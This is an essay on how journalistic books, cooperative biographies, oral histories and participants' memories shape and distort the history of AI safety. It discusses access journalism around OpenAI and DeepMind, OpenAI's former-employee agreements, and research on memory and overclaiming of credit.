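# Journalistic books and insider memoirs as sources on the history of AI safety: how they mislead and what corrects them

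## The books, memoirs and oral histories, and the claims that rest on them

AI safety is the field that works to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, from misuse by criminals and states to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Its first organisations date from around 2000. Some people who took up its concerns later founded companies that now lead the AI industry. Most readers who know this history learned it from journalists' books, biographies of the founders, and participants' recollections. How well these sources support a claim about who mattered depends on the kind of source and the kind of claim.

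A few names recur in nearly every account. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at most mental work. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI with researchers and engineers including Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher, left to found Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five others. Much of the money for safety research came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose funds come mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

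Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of AI safety*, a long online chronology. The line for 2019 comes from a profile in the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Ostrzega przed zagładą przez AI, a sam ją rozwija* ("He warns of doom from AI and develops it himself"), and the last line comes from ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026).

- 27 July 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute.
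- 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- 2013: the Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind; the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a non-profit.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI.
- 2019: OpenAI sets up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and takes a billion dollars from Microsoft.
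- 2021: the Amodeis and their colleagues found Anthropic.
- Late 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board fires Altman, who is back in charge a week later.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq at a valuation well above $1.5 trillion.

Even a bare list of dates involves selection. *Timeline of AI safety* aims to include most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the field and the launch of every safety organisation that could be dated. A donor who gave privately, or a researcher who never founded anything, was much less likely to be listed.

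### The kinds of source

Journalism, in the narrow sense, is work in which a reporter chooses the question and collects answers from people with differing interests. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), the earliest of the well-known examples here, is a history of the researchers who brought neural networks from universities to Google and its competitors. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) follows the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* treats OpenAI as the head of an extractive industry and draws on her reporting among Kenyan data workers and Chilean water activists as well as Silicon Valley engineers. Kevin Roose published *The AGI Chronicles* in October 2026, and told an interviewer in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* that "a neutral accounting of what happened" had been missing. Kirkus Reviews (2026) called it the best single explainer of how AI came about, but the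 same review wrongly expands AGI as "artificial generative intelligence", which shows the risk of learning a book's contents from its reviews.

A cooperative biography tells one person's life with that person's help, such as interviews or introductions. Some subjects also have control over the text. Walter Isaacson's *Elon Musk* (2023) is a cooperative biography, and so is *The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025), the first biography of Altman. Tim Wu, who reviewed *The Optimist* for the *New York Times*, noted Altman's cooperation but still judged the book critical. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) tells the history of DeepMind through Hassabis, who sat for long interviews. A cooperative biography can still be seriously researched, and Mallaby's has forty pages of references. But its chapters follow the subject's life, in this case from "Destiny" to an epilogue titled "Turing's champion".

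The field has few pure memoirs. Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, is mostly an argument about containing new technologies, with some recollections of DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies present AI systems, has a forthcoming book with Barss, *Smarter Than Us*. It is meant to explain why machines may soon surpass people, so it too may be more argument than recollection.

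An oral history presents recorded interviews in the speakers' own words. In *The Scaling Era* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, with Gavin Leech as editor, collects excerpts from his podcast interviews with guests including Amodei, Hassabis, Sutskever, Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg. He adds unpublished interviews with Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The term "oral history" fits a little loosely, because oral historians usually ask people to look back, whereas much of this book concerns how language models work and what might come next. The recordings show what guests were willing to predict on the day they spoke, but guests' accounts of earlier events, such as a decision made in 2017, are subject to the usual weaknesses of memory.

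The remaining kind is the community retrospective, which includes histories, anniversary posts and timelines that members of the field write about their own past, mostly on forums. These writers often know details that no outside reporter would think to ask for, and they tend to know each other.

| Work | Date | Subject | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metz, *Genius Makers* | 2021 | The researchers who brought neural networks into industry | Journalism |
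| Isaacson, *Elon Musk* | 2023 | Musk, including his part in founding OpenAI | Cooperative biography |
| Suleyman, *The Coming Wave* | 2023 | The containment of AI and biotechnology | Argument with elements of memoir |
| Olson, *Supremacy* | 2024 | OpenAI against DeepMind | Journalism |
| Hagey, *The Optimist* | 20 May 2025 | Altman | Cooperative biography |
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | 20 May 2025 | OpenAI and the costs of its growth | Journalism |
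| Patel, *The Scaling Era* | 2025 | AI from 2019 to 2025, in interviews | Oral history |
| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | March 2026 | Hassabis and DeepMind | Cooperative biography |
| Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* | 6 October 2026 | The race to build AGI, from 2015 | Journalism |

These books share informants. Hassabis and Sutskever both talked to Mallaby and to Patel. Suleyman, who wrote his own book, and Hinton are also among Mallaby's sources. When two of the books agree about a meeting, the agreement may come from independent sources, meaning accounts that do not trace back to the same informant or document, or from one person telling the same story twice. The authors also have smaller ties, since Isaacson supplied praise for Mallaby's book and Olson for Hao's.

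### The missing biography of Dario Amodei

No trade publisher seems to have published a biography of Amodei based on reporting, even though he ran one of the largest public companies in the world by November 2026. Several books look like biographies of this kind.

The most visible is St. John (2026), *The Scaling Curve*, on sale since February 2026 under the name Claude St. John. Claude is also the name of Anthropic's AI model. The book's listing on NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers advance copies, has no publisher's name, and the only sources in the description are "extensive research" and Amodei's own public statements. Goodreads reviewers said the author seemed to have interviewed nobody. Several alleged that a language model wrote the text, and one said the project was the work of an Anthropic employee who fed Amodei's papers, speeches and interviews to the model over two weekends.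 None of them gave proof. Even so, 57 per cent of readers who rated the book gave it five stars, and the reviewer who described the two weekends had taken the opening pages for good journalism.

A second title, *Dario Amodei: Human After Machine*, circulates under the name James Munoz. The ThriftBooks listing, *Dario Amodei*, names no publisher and doesn't say where the information came from. The third, *跨越技術的青春期* ("Crossing the Adolescence of Technology"; 金, 2026), has an identifiable author, a lawyer who posted the book as a PDF on a personal website in July 2026. Its title and last two chapter titles echo Amodei's own essays, "The Adolescence of Technology" and "Machines of Loving Grace".

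This is part of a wider trade. *Who Is Blake Whiting?*, an essay in The American Scholar, concerns a prolific historian on Amazon who does not exist. The essay's author, who writes on science and history, found his own magazine features reshuffled in books sold under Whiting's name. A biography of Amodei assembled from his essays and podcast appearances adds no new informant, so if it agrees with what Amodei has said about himself, it does not confirm it.

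There are reported articles about Amodei. The reporter for Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* interviewed him, and The Standard's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a profile from the news agency AFP, quotes former colleagues by name. But anyone comparing the founders has much less to work from on Amodei than on Altman and Hassabis, who each have a biographer who spent years on them. Amodei appears mainly in books about other people or the whole industry, and in his own writing.

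### Events, reasons, and who made the difference

Readers take three sorts of claim from this literature: that something happened, why it happened, and that one person made the difference.

Claims about events are the easiest to support. One good document, or two witnesses who did not get the story from each other, is enough to establish that OpenAI's directors fired Altman on a video call on 17 November 2023. Errors still occur, even in dates. According to the description of St. John's book, Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic within weeks, but Rzeczpospolita dates his departure to the end of 2020. A dated announcement would resolve this small discrepancy.

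Claims about motives are harder to verify, because the best-placed witness is usually the person with the most at stake. Accounts of Amodei's motives, for example, differ. 金 opens with the death of his father in 2006 from a rare disease for which doctors found an effective treatment a few years later, and treats that loss as the turning point of his life. Michael Berry, who advised his doctoral work at Princeton, told the AFP reporter that Amodei had been idealistic in a scientific sense and wanted skills that might let him cure diseases. Olivier Marre, who worked with him on a device for studying the retina, remembered no "strong moral or ethical quest", only an ambitious man who wanted recognition. An anonymous witness in The Standard places the turning point later, when Amodei became interested in AI and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with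 limited resources. Anthropic replied that he does not identify as part of that community. Roose told CBS News that Amodei's fear of AI is sincere and traced it to his admiration for Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and then urged the United States to build the bomb before Germany could.

These accounts do not strictly contradict one another, because a person can want to cure diseases, want recognition and admire Szilard in the same year. So no single fact refutes any of them. Each witness is also describing a young man who has since become famous.

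The most helpful check on such claims is a document written at the time, before anyone knew the outcome, such as the Singularity Institute's tax returns. American tax-exempt organisations must file an annual return, the Form 990, and make it public. *Timeline of AI safety* records that the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" from 2000 to 2006, and changed the wording in 2007. Someone who knows the institute, now called MIRI, only from its later warnings might suppose that its founders had set out to stop such machines, but the returns show that they had set out to build one. Such documents can still mislead, since organisations word them for the authorities who will read them, but they are not shaped by hindsight.

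Such records are scarcer than one would expect for so recent a history. Roose began his book partly because he worried about this, in an industry he described as running on "auto-deleting Signal chats, house parties, and Twitter anons". He asked researchers for photographs and old Slack threads. He feared that, among other things, "who saw it coming first" would go unrecorded, a concern that already shifts from what happened to who deserves credit for it.

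Credit of that sort rests on counterfactual influence, the difference a person or organisation made compared with what would have happened without them. Roose's *The Essay That Started the AI Race* credits this kind of influence to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a memo Amodei wrote for his OpenAI colleagues in 2017. Most researchers at the time built specialised systems for narrow problems. Amodei argued that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from a large, loosely structured mass of computing power with the right training, and that making models bigger would work better than making them cleverer. OpenAI never published the memo, but Roose judges that it "may have started the AI race", since it led the company to scale up its language models.

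That judgement combines several claims. The first is that Amodei wrote the memo, which is a claim about an event, and Roose quotes from the text. The second is that the memo changed minds at OpenAI. This is a claim about people's reasons, and it rests on several early employees, whom Roose does not name, describing years later what had persuaded them. The third is that the memo started the race, which depends on what would have happened if Amodei had never written it, and nobody witnessed that.

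Let *p* be the probability that OpenAI would scale up its language models with the memo, and *q* the probability that it would have done so without it. The memo's influence on that outcome is *p* − *q*. Because OpenAI did scale up, a reader may assume in hindsight that *p* was close to 1, and the estimate of influence then depends on *q*. For illustration, a *q* of 0.2 would mean that the memo mattered a great deal, while a *q* of 0.9 would mean that OpenAI would probably have scaled up anyway. The employees' recollections are consistent with either value, because someone the memo persuaded in 2017 might have come to the same view in 2018 for another reason.

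The same reporting contains hints that *q* was not tiny. Roose mentions that the computer scientist Richard Sutton popularised similar ideas a few years later in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". Amodei had first noticed the effect of scale while working with colleagues on speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu. According to The Standard, Hinton's work was already showing that bigger models perform better while Amodei was still a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. With that many people close to the idea, the memo may have affected when the race began more than whether it happened. An earlier start could still matter a good deal, because safety research would have had less time to prepare.

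Other people credit other starting points. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in his endorsement of Mallaby's book that Hassabis "set off the AI revolution". *Timeline of AI safety* gives the release of ChatGPT as the likely trigger of the "arms race" among companies. These claims could all be right in the counterfactual sense. If each step was necessary, removing any one would have prevented the outcome, so every step gets full credit and the shares add up to far more than 100 per cent. If instead several people were ready to take the same step, removing one of them would have changed almost nothing, however hard that person worked.

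Deciding between those possibilities takes evidence that a biographer has little reason to collect: what other laboratories were about to try, whom a funder would have backed instead, and who else wanted the job. Mallaby did consult Hassabis's rivals and detractors, which is better than most biographers do. Even so, Sutskever can report what he did at OpenAI while DeepMind existed, but he can only guess what he would have done if Hassabis had stayed in neuroscience.

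## How access shapes what an author can report

Access journalism is reporting that depends on continued cooperation from the people it covers. The term is usually an insult, but nobody could write much about the inside of an AI company without some of it. The companies publish little about how they reach decisions, so an author who wants to know why DeepMind or OpenAI did something has to ask the people involved. Many of them still work in the industry and care how the answer will look.

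### What the two sides exchange

A subject who cooperates with a biographer mainly gives time. *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, an announcement from the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow, puts his conversations with Hassabis at more than thirty hours. That is long enough to go through a career in detail and return to a story that didn't sound right the first time.

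A subject can also grant an author access. Mallaby, as quoted in AI Book Review, "negotiated deep access" to both Hassabis and DeepMind in November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Neither side could have known what sort of story it was agreeing to. The timing counts slightly in the book's favour, because Hassabis can't have granted access in response to ChatGPT's success.

Documents are often more useful to a reporter than conversation. In *media training (ft. kevin roose)*, an interview with his research collaborator Jasmine Sun, Roose said that when he reported on YouTube and political extremism, he looked for someone who would hand over their whole viewing history, because people don't reliably remember what they have watched or how often. He also recognized that people start to tidy their records once they expect a reporter to ask for them.

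In return, the author accepts rules about attribution. When a source talks on background, the reporter can use the information but not name the source. Roose made this the default for *The AGI Chronicles*, telling potential sources that all conversations would be on background and unattributed. Reporters have good reasons to offer such terms. When Hao profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in 2020, many current and former staff insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*.

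The unnamed employees who told Roose about Amodei's 2017 memo would have more of a stake in the memo having been important if they later followed Amodei to Anthropic than if they stayed at OpenAI. Readers can't tell which they did, or whether the same people also talked to Hagey or Hao.

Besides anonymity, some subjects ask to check their quotations or read the manuscript. Checking quotations can catch a misheard number, but it can also let the speaker take back the most interesting sentence. The Council's announcement mentions no such arrangement between Mallaby and Hassabis, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because publicity copy would be unlikely to mention one.

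Authors also owe their subjects goodwill, though no written agreement says so. More than three years passed between Mallaby's agreement with DeepMind and the publication of his book. An author halfway through such a project has a lot to lose if the subject stops answering questions, especially when the publisher is selling the book partly on its access. The publisher's description of Mallaby's book advertises "unprecedented access".

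Hao's experience suggests that the hope of access can affect reporting before a company grants any. She told the news site Mashable, in an interview reposted as Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), that OpenAI first said it would cooperate with her book and discussed terms with her for almost six months. During that time she hesitated to contact employees directly, because she was still negotiating with the communications team for interviews. She began to wonder whether the company was sincere or was holding out interviews as a "carrot" to limit whom she approached. When time ran short she started emailing staff anyway, and OpenAI withdrew its cooperation. She suspects the emails annoyed the company, which had other books to choose from.

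This is Hao's account alone, and she can only guess at OpenAI's reasons. But she does know about her own hesitation, and admitting it doesn't flatter her. OpenAI gave up nothing by making its promise, yet the promise seems to have kept a critical reporter from approaching its staff for some months.

A subject who cooperates with an author may also vouch for that author in public. Before the books appeared, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had participated in only two of them, Hagey's and one that Ashlee Vance was writing. He complained that "some people are so intent on twisting things" but said that Hagey and Vance were trying to get things right. The post may have backfired as an attempt to steer readers, since Hao said it made other journalists more curious about her book.

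### Traces of access in *The Infinity Machine*

Some effects of access are small enough to miss. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* pointed out that Mallaby keeps reminding readers where he met Hassabis, mostly in a cosy North London pub near the Hassabis family home. The reviewer took this as a deliberate contrast with Musk and Altman. There is no reason to doubt that they met there, but somebody chose the pub, and the setting makes Hassabis seem down-to-earth without Mallaby having to argue the point.

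Motives are a bigger problem. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". Hassabis himself supplies much of the evidence for this. Thirty hours with him should help an author judge his motives, but at least one witness in the same book gives a reason for caution. According to The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), Suleyman was dismayed by how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of his employees. If Suleyman is right, what Hassabis says about his own motives deserves less weight, however many hours of it there are. Suleyman has his own interests, too. He is presumably the "estranged cofounder" in the Council's list of interviewees, and he now leads a group at Microsoft, a competitor of Google.

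The Critic's reviewer went further and complained that Mallaby doesn't let doubts about AGI disturb "the hero's journey". Part of this complaint has little to do with access, because the reviewer thinks AGI is an unattainable goal and wants to know why a man as able as Hassabis is selling it. Someone who thinks AGI is feasible would see less need for Mallaby to ask that question.

Digitopoly's *Book review*, which recommends the book, makes a more useful criticism. It praises the richness of Mallaby's insider account but notes that he leaves out public funders of science. In 2009 the US National Science Foundation gave half a million dollars to Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind the image collection ImageNet, when, the reviewer writes, "no one else would". ImageNet helped Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky make their 2012 breakthrough with neural networks. Mallaby credits Li's foresight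 and persistence but doesn't mention the grant. The reviewer also wanted to know how DeepMind's discoveries got into Google's services, and why some of them worked better there than others.

Hassabis would not think to introduce his biographer to a grant officer in Washington or an engineer on a Google product. Mallaby could have found them anyway, so access doesn't excuse the omission, but it does make it more likely. For readers trying to learn who mattered, leaving someone out is worse than flattering someone, because they can discount flattery but can't correct for a person the book never mentions.

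### Hagey and Hao compared

Comparing two books about OpenAI is the best way to test how access affects an author's reporting. Hagey's *The Optimist* and Hao's *Empire of AI* came out on the same day, a year and a half after the board fired Altman.

Hagey's book began as a Wall Street Journal profile of Altman that she and Berber Jin published in spring 2023, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* described the book as "what could be called the authorised version", because she had access to Altman, his family and friends, and many of the other main characters. Her British publisher says she conducted more than 200 interviews, while a blurb carried by OPEX Society's *Keach Hagey* says more than 250. The difference may only reflect when the blurb was written, and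 readers can't tell from either number how many separate witnesses support a given story.

For her 2020 profile of OpenAI, Hao spent three days at its office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews. She concluded that the way the company operated in private did not match its public claims. Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, writes that Hao was alarmed by what she found. OpenAI kept its distance from her when she was working on the book, but she still had sources. In November 2023, during the crisis over Altman's firing, she and Charlie Warzel published an article that drew on her research for the book. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, said it contained details he hadn't seen reported anywhere else.

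The two authors agree on a surprising amount, given how differently they worked. Shakeel Hashim, who reviewed both books in Transformer's *Book Review*, found that Hao corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's account and often expanded on it. Both describe colleagues at Loopt, Altman's first start-up, who did not trust him, and both report that he told people at OpenAI conflicting stories before the board fired him.

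Hagey, the author Altman cooperated with, reports some of the most awkward facts about him. She writes that a dozen of Loopt's senior leaders called for his replacement. She also writes that Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, fired him as its head after he spent much of his time on OpenAI. He had used Y Combinator equity to help recruit people to OpenAI, which some of the firm's partners saw as a possible conflict of interest. His use of the equity also bears on who deserves credit for OpenAI, because part of what drew its early staff came from another organisation.

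The agreement between Hagey's and Hao's books is stronger evidence if their sources were independent, but many may not have been. According to the Wikipedia article on Hao's book, the two relied on similar sources. Still, the overlap suggests that Hagey did not drop damaging stories to keep Altman's cooperation, because Hao, who did not have his cooperation to lose, tells largely the same ones.

The books differ more over what Altman's behaviour means. The reviewer in The Economist thought that Hagey explains some of it away as a dislike of conflict and Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. Hao accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission. Hashim saw a similar split over the scandal about agreements OpenAI made departing employees sign. He found Hagey "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word", while Hao treated it as another example of Altman lying. The two authors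 mostly agree about events, so access seems to matter more for how they explain motives, which readers have the least evidence to judge.

Access also gives an author material that nobody else can confirm. Altman told Hagey that as a child in St. Louis he was "thinking that someday the computer was going to learn to think". According to her book, at the start of college he also wrote a list of what he wanted to work on, with AI at the top. Hashim was struck by how constant Altman's character and interests seem in her telling. Some of the evidence for that constancy is Altman's own account of himself. The list is much stronger evidence if the original still exists.

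OpenAI chose whom to admit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access. Hao told the company at the start that she would bring a critical perspective. Her view of the AI industry as an empire dates from her articles of 2020 and 2021, before she decided to centre the book on OpenAI. She would probably have written a harsher book than Hagey's even with thirty hours of Altman's time. The difference in tone therefore overstates how much access changes an author, because some of it reflects which authors a company lets in.

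### Pressure on reporters in general

In *Avoiding Bad Press* (2011), the management researchers James Westphal and David Deephouse studied the same exchange across many companies, using surveys of chief executives and journalists together with the journalists' published coverage. Executives whose companies had reported poor earnings tended to ingratiate themselves more with journalists, for instance through compliments and favours. Journalists who received this treatment later wrote less negatively about the company and its leaders. Executives also punished critical reporters by reducing contact with them.

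Guy Shani and Westphal followed this up in *Persona Non Grata?* (2016). They found that a journalist who criticised one company's leadership could lose contact with chief executives at other companies, and that journalists who experienced this wrote less negative coverage afterwards.

These studies cover business journalism, where a reporter needs the same executives again next quarter. A book author might never need the subject again, which gives some reason to expect a weaker effect in books. But Hagey also reports for the Wall Street Journal, and Roose writes a column for the New York Times and co-hosts a technology podcast, so both still have work to do on the industry after their books come out. The 2016 result matters here because the AI industry is small. If executives at one laboratory avoid a writer who was hard on another laboratory, the writer can't escape the pressure by switching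 subjects.

### What access does not explain

Authors with access to their subjects can still write critically about them. The Economist's reviewer called Hagey's book the authorised version but also said that it was "no hagiography". Ronan Farrow talked to Altman many times over the eighteen months he spent on a profile of more than 17,000 words. The profile included a source who described Altman as "unconstrained by the truth", according to the introduction to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*.

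Roose's best-known article also began with access. In February 2023 Microsoft let a small group of journalists try a new chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. Roose told Sun that he was playing around with it one evening when the conversation turned strange. It lasted two hours, and the New York Times printed the whole transcript. Microsoft almost certainly didn't want that story. The complete transcript helped because readers didn't have to trust Roose's memory or anyone's goodwill.

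These cases show that a determined reporter can take what a subject offers and still write something unwelcome, but something may still be lost. A reviewer who calls a book "no hagiography" is judging its tone, which any reader can see. Omissions are harder to notice. Hashim could tell that Hagey had been gentle about the exit agreements partly because he could compare her account with Hao's, which came out the same day. Most biographies don't have a rival published at the same time.

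Being denied access can also slant an author's reporting. Hao told Mashable that losing OpenAI's cooperation disheartened her, because it would be harder to reflect the company's perspective accurately. She later decided it had been a blessing, since it made her report more aggressively. Exclusion can have both effects. An excluded author depends on people willing to talk without permission, and unhappy people are often more willing. Hashim called her reporting exemplary, but he objected that she passes on the views of prominent AI critics uncritically and dismisses catastrophic risks as speculative. For a history of AI safety, the objection about catastrophic risks is more serious than any harshness towards Altman, because a writer who regards such risks as a distraction has little reason to find out which safety researchers changed what. OpenAI's refusal to cooperate probably didn't cause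 this problem, since Hao's outlook came first.

Readers of both kinds of book can give extra weight to findings that run against the author's inclinations. Sceptics initially told Hao that talk of AI killing everyone, or bringing utopia, was a way to sell products, and she said she had assumed it was just rhetoric. Then she met people whose voices quivered as they told her AGI could destroy humanity, and she concluded that at least some of them meant it. Her account is stronger evidence that fear of AI inside the industry was sincere than the same account would be from an author whom OpenAI had invited in. Hagey's chapters on Loopt and Y Combinator deserve extra weight for the same reason, though their findings point in the other direction.

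### Contracts that kept former employees quiet

An author whom a company turns away can still approach people who have left it. OpenAI had made this harder than outsiders knew. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to disparage it or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, had refused to sign when he left that spring and expected to lose his equity.

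Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take equity back, including some with Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Hashim thought that Hagey had let Altman have the last word on this episode.

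A secret agreement of this kind distorts a history in a way that is hard to notice, because a reporter who calls a former employee and gets a polite refusal may assume the person has no particular complaint. Someone who had signed could not correct that impression without breaking the agreement. Hagey and Hao both did part of their research before May 2024. Until then, the former staff most likely to talk were those who had signed nothing, those willing to risk their equity, and those with only good things to say. A history of AI safety most needs testimony from people who left OpenAI over its approach to safety and still held a lot of equity, but they had the strongest reason to keep quiet.

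The release came a year before both books appeared, so the authors had time to go back to people who had turned them down. Because many of their sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how often the authors did this.

### Checking the text

Some mistakes have nothing to do with an author's relations with a company. Book publishers generally leave fact-checking to the author, who may or may not pay somebody to do it, and their lawyers read mainly for libel. In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the roughly 88,000 residents of Cerrillos. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation and described himself to WIRED as "just some guy", calculated in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025) that this left each resident with about 0.2 litres a day, less than a person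 needs to drink. He suspected that somebody had confused litres with cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger. Hao (2025) confirmed in her correction that a Chilean government document had labelled cubic meters as litres. The correct ratio was 1.045, so the centre could have used slightly more water than the residents did. Masley thinks even that is too high, because it treats the most water Google could draw as the amount it would use. Hao kept the figure with the words "could use", took full responsibility for the error, and sent the new text to her publisher. When Masley published his criticism, the book had been on sale for almost six months and had nearly a thousand reviews on Amazon, and as far as he knew nobody else had noticed the error.

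## How participants' memories come to favour the person remembering

Fact-checking does little to correct an error that begins in a witness's memory, because a witness phoned by a checker will usually repeat the mistake just as sincerely. Psychologists have found several kinds of memory error that tend to exaggerate the role or foresight of the person remembering, and these distort a history more than random errors would.

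### John Dean and the Nixon tapes

Researchers can rarely compare an important witness's memory with a recording, but Neisser (1981) did so in *John Dean's Memory*. Dean was the White House lawyer who helped cover up the Nixon administration's part in the Watergate burglary. In June 1973 he testified to a Senate committee, opening with a 245-page statement that described dozens of meetings. He had kept no diary, so he had gone through newspaper cuttings and tried to recall what he was doing at the time of each story. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then discovered that Nixon had been secretly taping conversations in the Oval Office.

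Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two conversations. The first was on 15 September 1972, when Dean met Nixon and his chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, just after a grand jury had indicted only the burglars and two minor figures. Dean testified nine months later that Nixon had begun by telling him that he, Dean, had done a good job. He remembered replying that others had done harder things, and warning that the cover-up might one day unravel. None of this is in the transcript of the opening, and later in the meeting Dean predicted that nothing would "come crashing down". Nixon did praise him at one point, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot this. Neisser thought that Dean had described the meeting as it should have gone.

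Dean remembered 21 March 1973 much better. That day he told Nixon that there was a cancer close to the presidency, and his testimony about the first hour matches the gist of the transcript. But he had prepared that hour as a report and delivered it much as planned. He also strengthened his warning, telling the senators he had said the cancer would kill the president, which he hadn't. He barely mentioned the rest of the meeting, after Haldeman joined.

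Nixon said several times that day that he could get a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered him saying this at a meeting eight days earlier. He could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling his chair back and leaning towards Haldeman as he spoke, but the remark isn't in the transcript of the earlier meeting.

Dean was still right that Nixon knew about the cover-up and wanted it to succeed, which was what the committee most needed to know. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for a memory that feels like one event but draws on a series of similar ones. Nixon returned to the million dollars so often that Dean correctly remembered that he was willing to pay it but misremembered the occasion.

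By the same reasoning, a founder's memory of the general attitude in a laboratory may deserve more trust than the scene that illustrates it, but biographers need scenes. Founders also tell their origin stories repeatedly to investors, recruits and podcasters, and readers may take the consistency as a sign of accuracy. Rehearsal helped Dean in March because he had settled on his words before the meeting, whereas rehearsing a story afterwards only reinforces whatever version the speaker started with.

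Neisser warned that this was a single case, and guessed that Dean, who was ambitious and under great pressure, reconstructed his memories more than most people would. But ambitious people with a lot at stake are common in the AI industry.

### Shares that add up to more than the whole

When several people remember the same joint work, researchers don't need a recording to measure how much they inflate their own roles, because the shares they claim should total 100 per cent. The tendency of a group's members to claim shares that add up to more is called overclaiming.

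In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked both partners in 37 married couples how much of the responsibility they each had for 20 household activities. The two partners' claims added up to 103 per cent on average, according to Schroeder's *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (2017). The excess was small, but couples also overclaimed responsibility for starting arguments and messing up the house, which people who only wanted to look good would have claimed less of. Ross and Sicoly's explanation was that people recall their own contributions more easily than anyone else's.

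If that is right, overclaiming should grow with the size of the group, since there are more colleagues to overlook. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016), tested this in four studies:

- In data on academic articles, the authors' claims totalled about 205 per cent for articles with three authors and 261 per cent for those with six. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers filled in missing claims from those of first authors, who usually do the most work.
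- Among 699 MBA students, study groups of eight or more claimed over 140 per cent on average.
- At a Chicago museum the researchers randomly assigned 339 visitors to teams of three or six, who competed at squeezing a handgrip with a built-in counter. The smaller teams claimed 104 per cent and the larger ones nearly 114 per cent.
- Of 1,962 people online, those asked to remember working in a small group gave answers that implied a total of 141 per cent. For those asked to remember a large group it was 171 per cent.

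The museum experiment is the best evidence that group size causes overclaiming, because visitors were randomly assigned to large teams. It also produced the smallest totals. Visitors had just watched their teammates squeeze, and squeezes are easy to count. People recalling years later how much each founder contributed to a company's early strategy are more like the online participants, who had to rely on memory and had no agreed unit of work. All four studies come from one research team, though, so a replication by other researchers would make the size of the effect more certain.

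Suppose five founders claim 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 per cent of a joint achievement, a total of 150 per cent. If each has inflated their true share by the same factor, that factor is 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5, because the true shares must total 100 per cent. Dividing each claim by 1.5 then gives the true share.

| Founder | Claim | Corrected by dividing by 1.5 | Corrected by subtracting 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
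| First | 40% | 26.7% | 30% |
| Second | 35% | 23.3% | 25% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Fourth | 25% | 16.7% | 15% |
| Fifth | 20% | 13.3% | 10% |

It is a strong assumption that every founder inflated their share by the same proportion, so the correction is rough. The last column shows the result if each founder instead added ten points. Removing those points also brings the total to 100, but it gives the first founder 30 per cent rather than 26.7. The first founder's claim could even be exactly right, with the others having exaggerated more. We can't tell from the claims alone which of these is true, but the last four add up to 110 per cent, so at least one of those four founders must be claiming too much.

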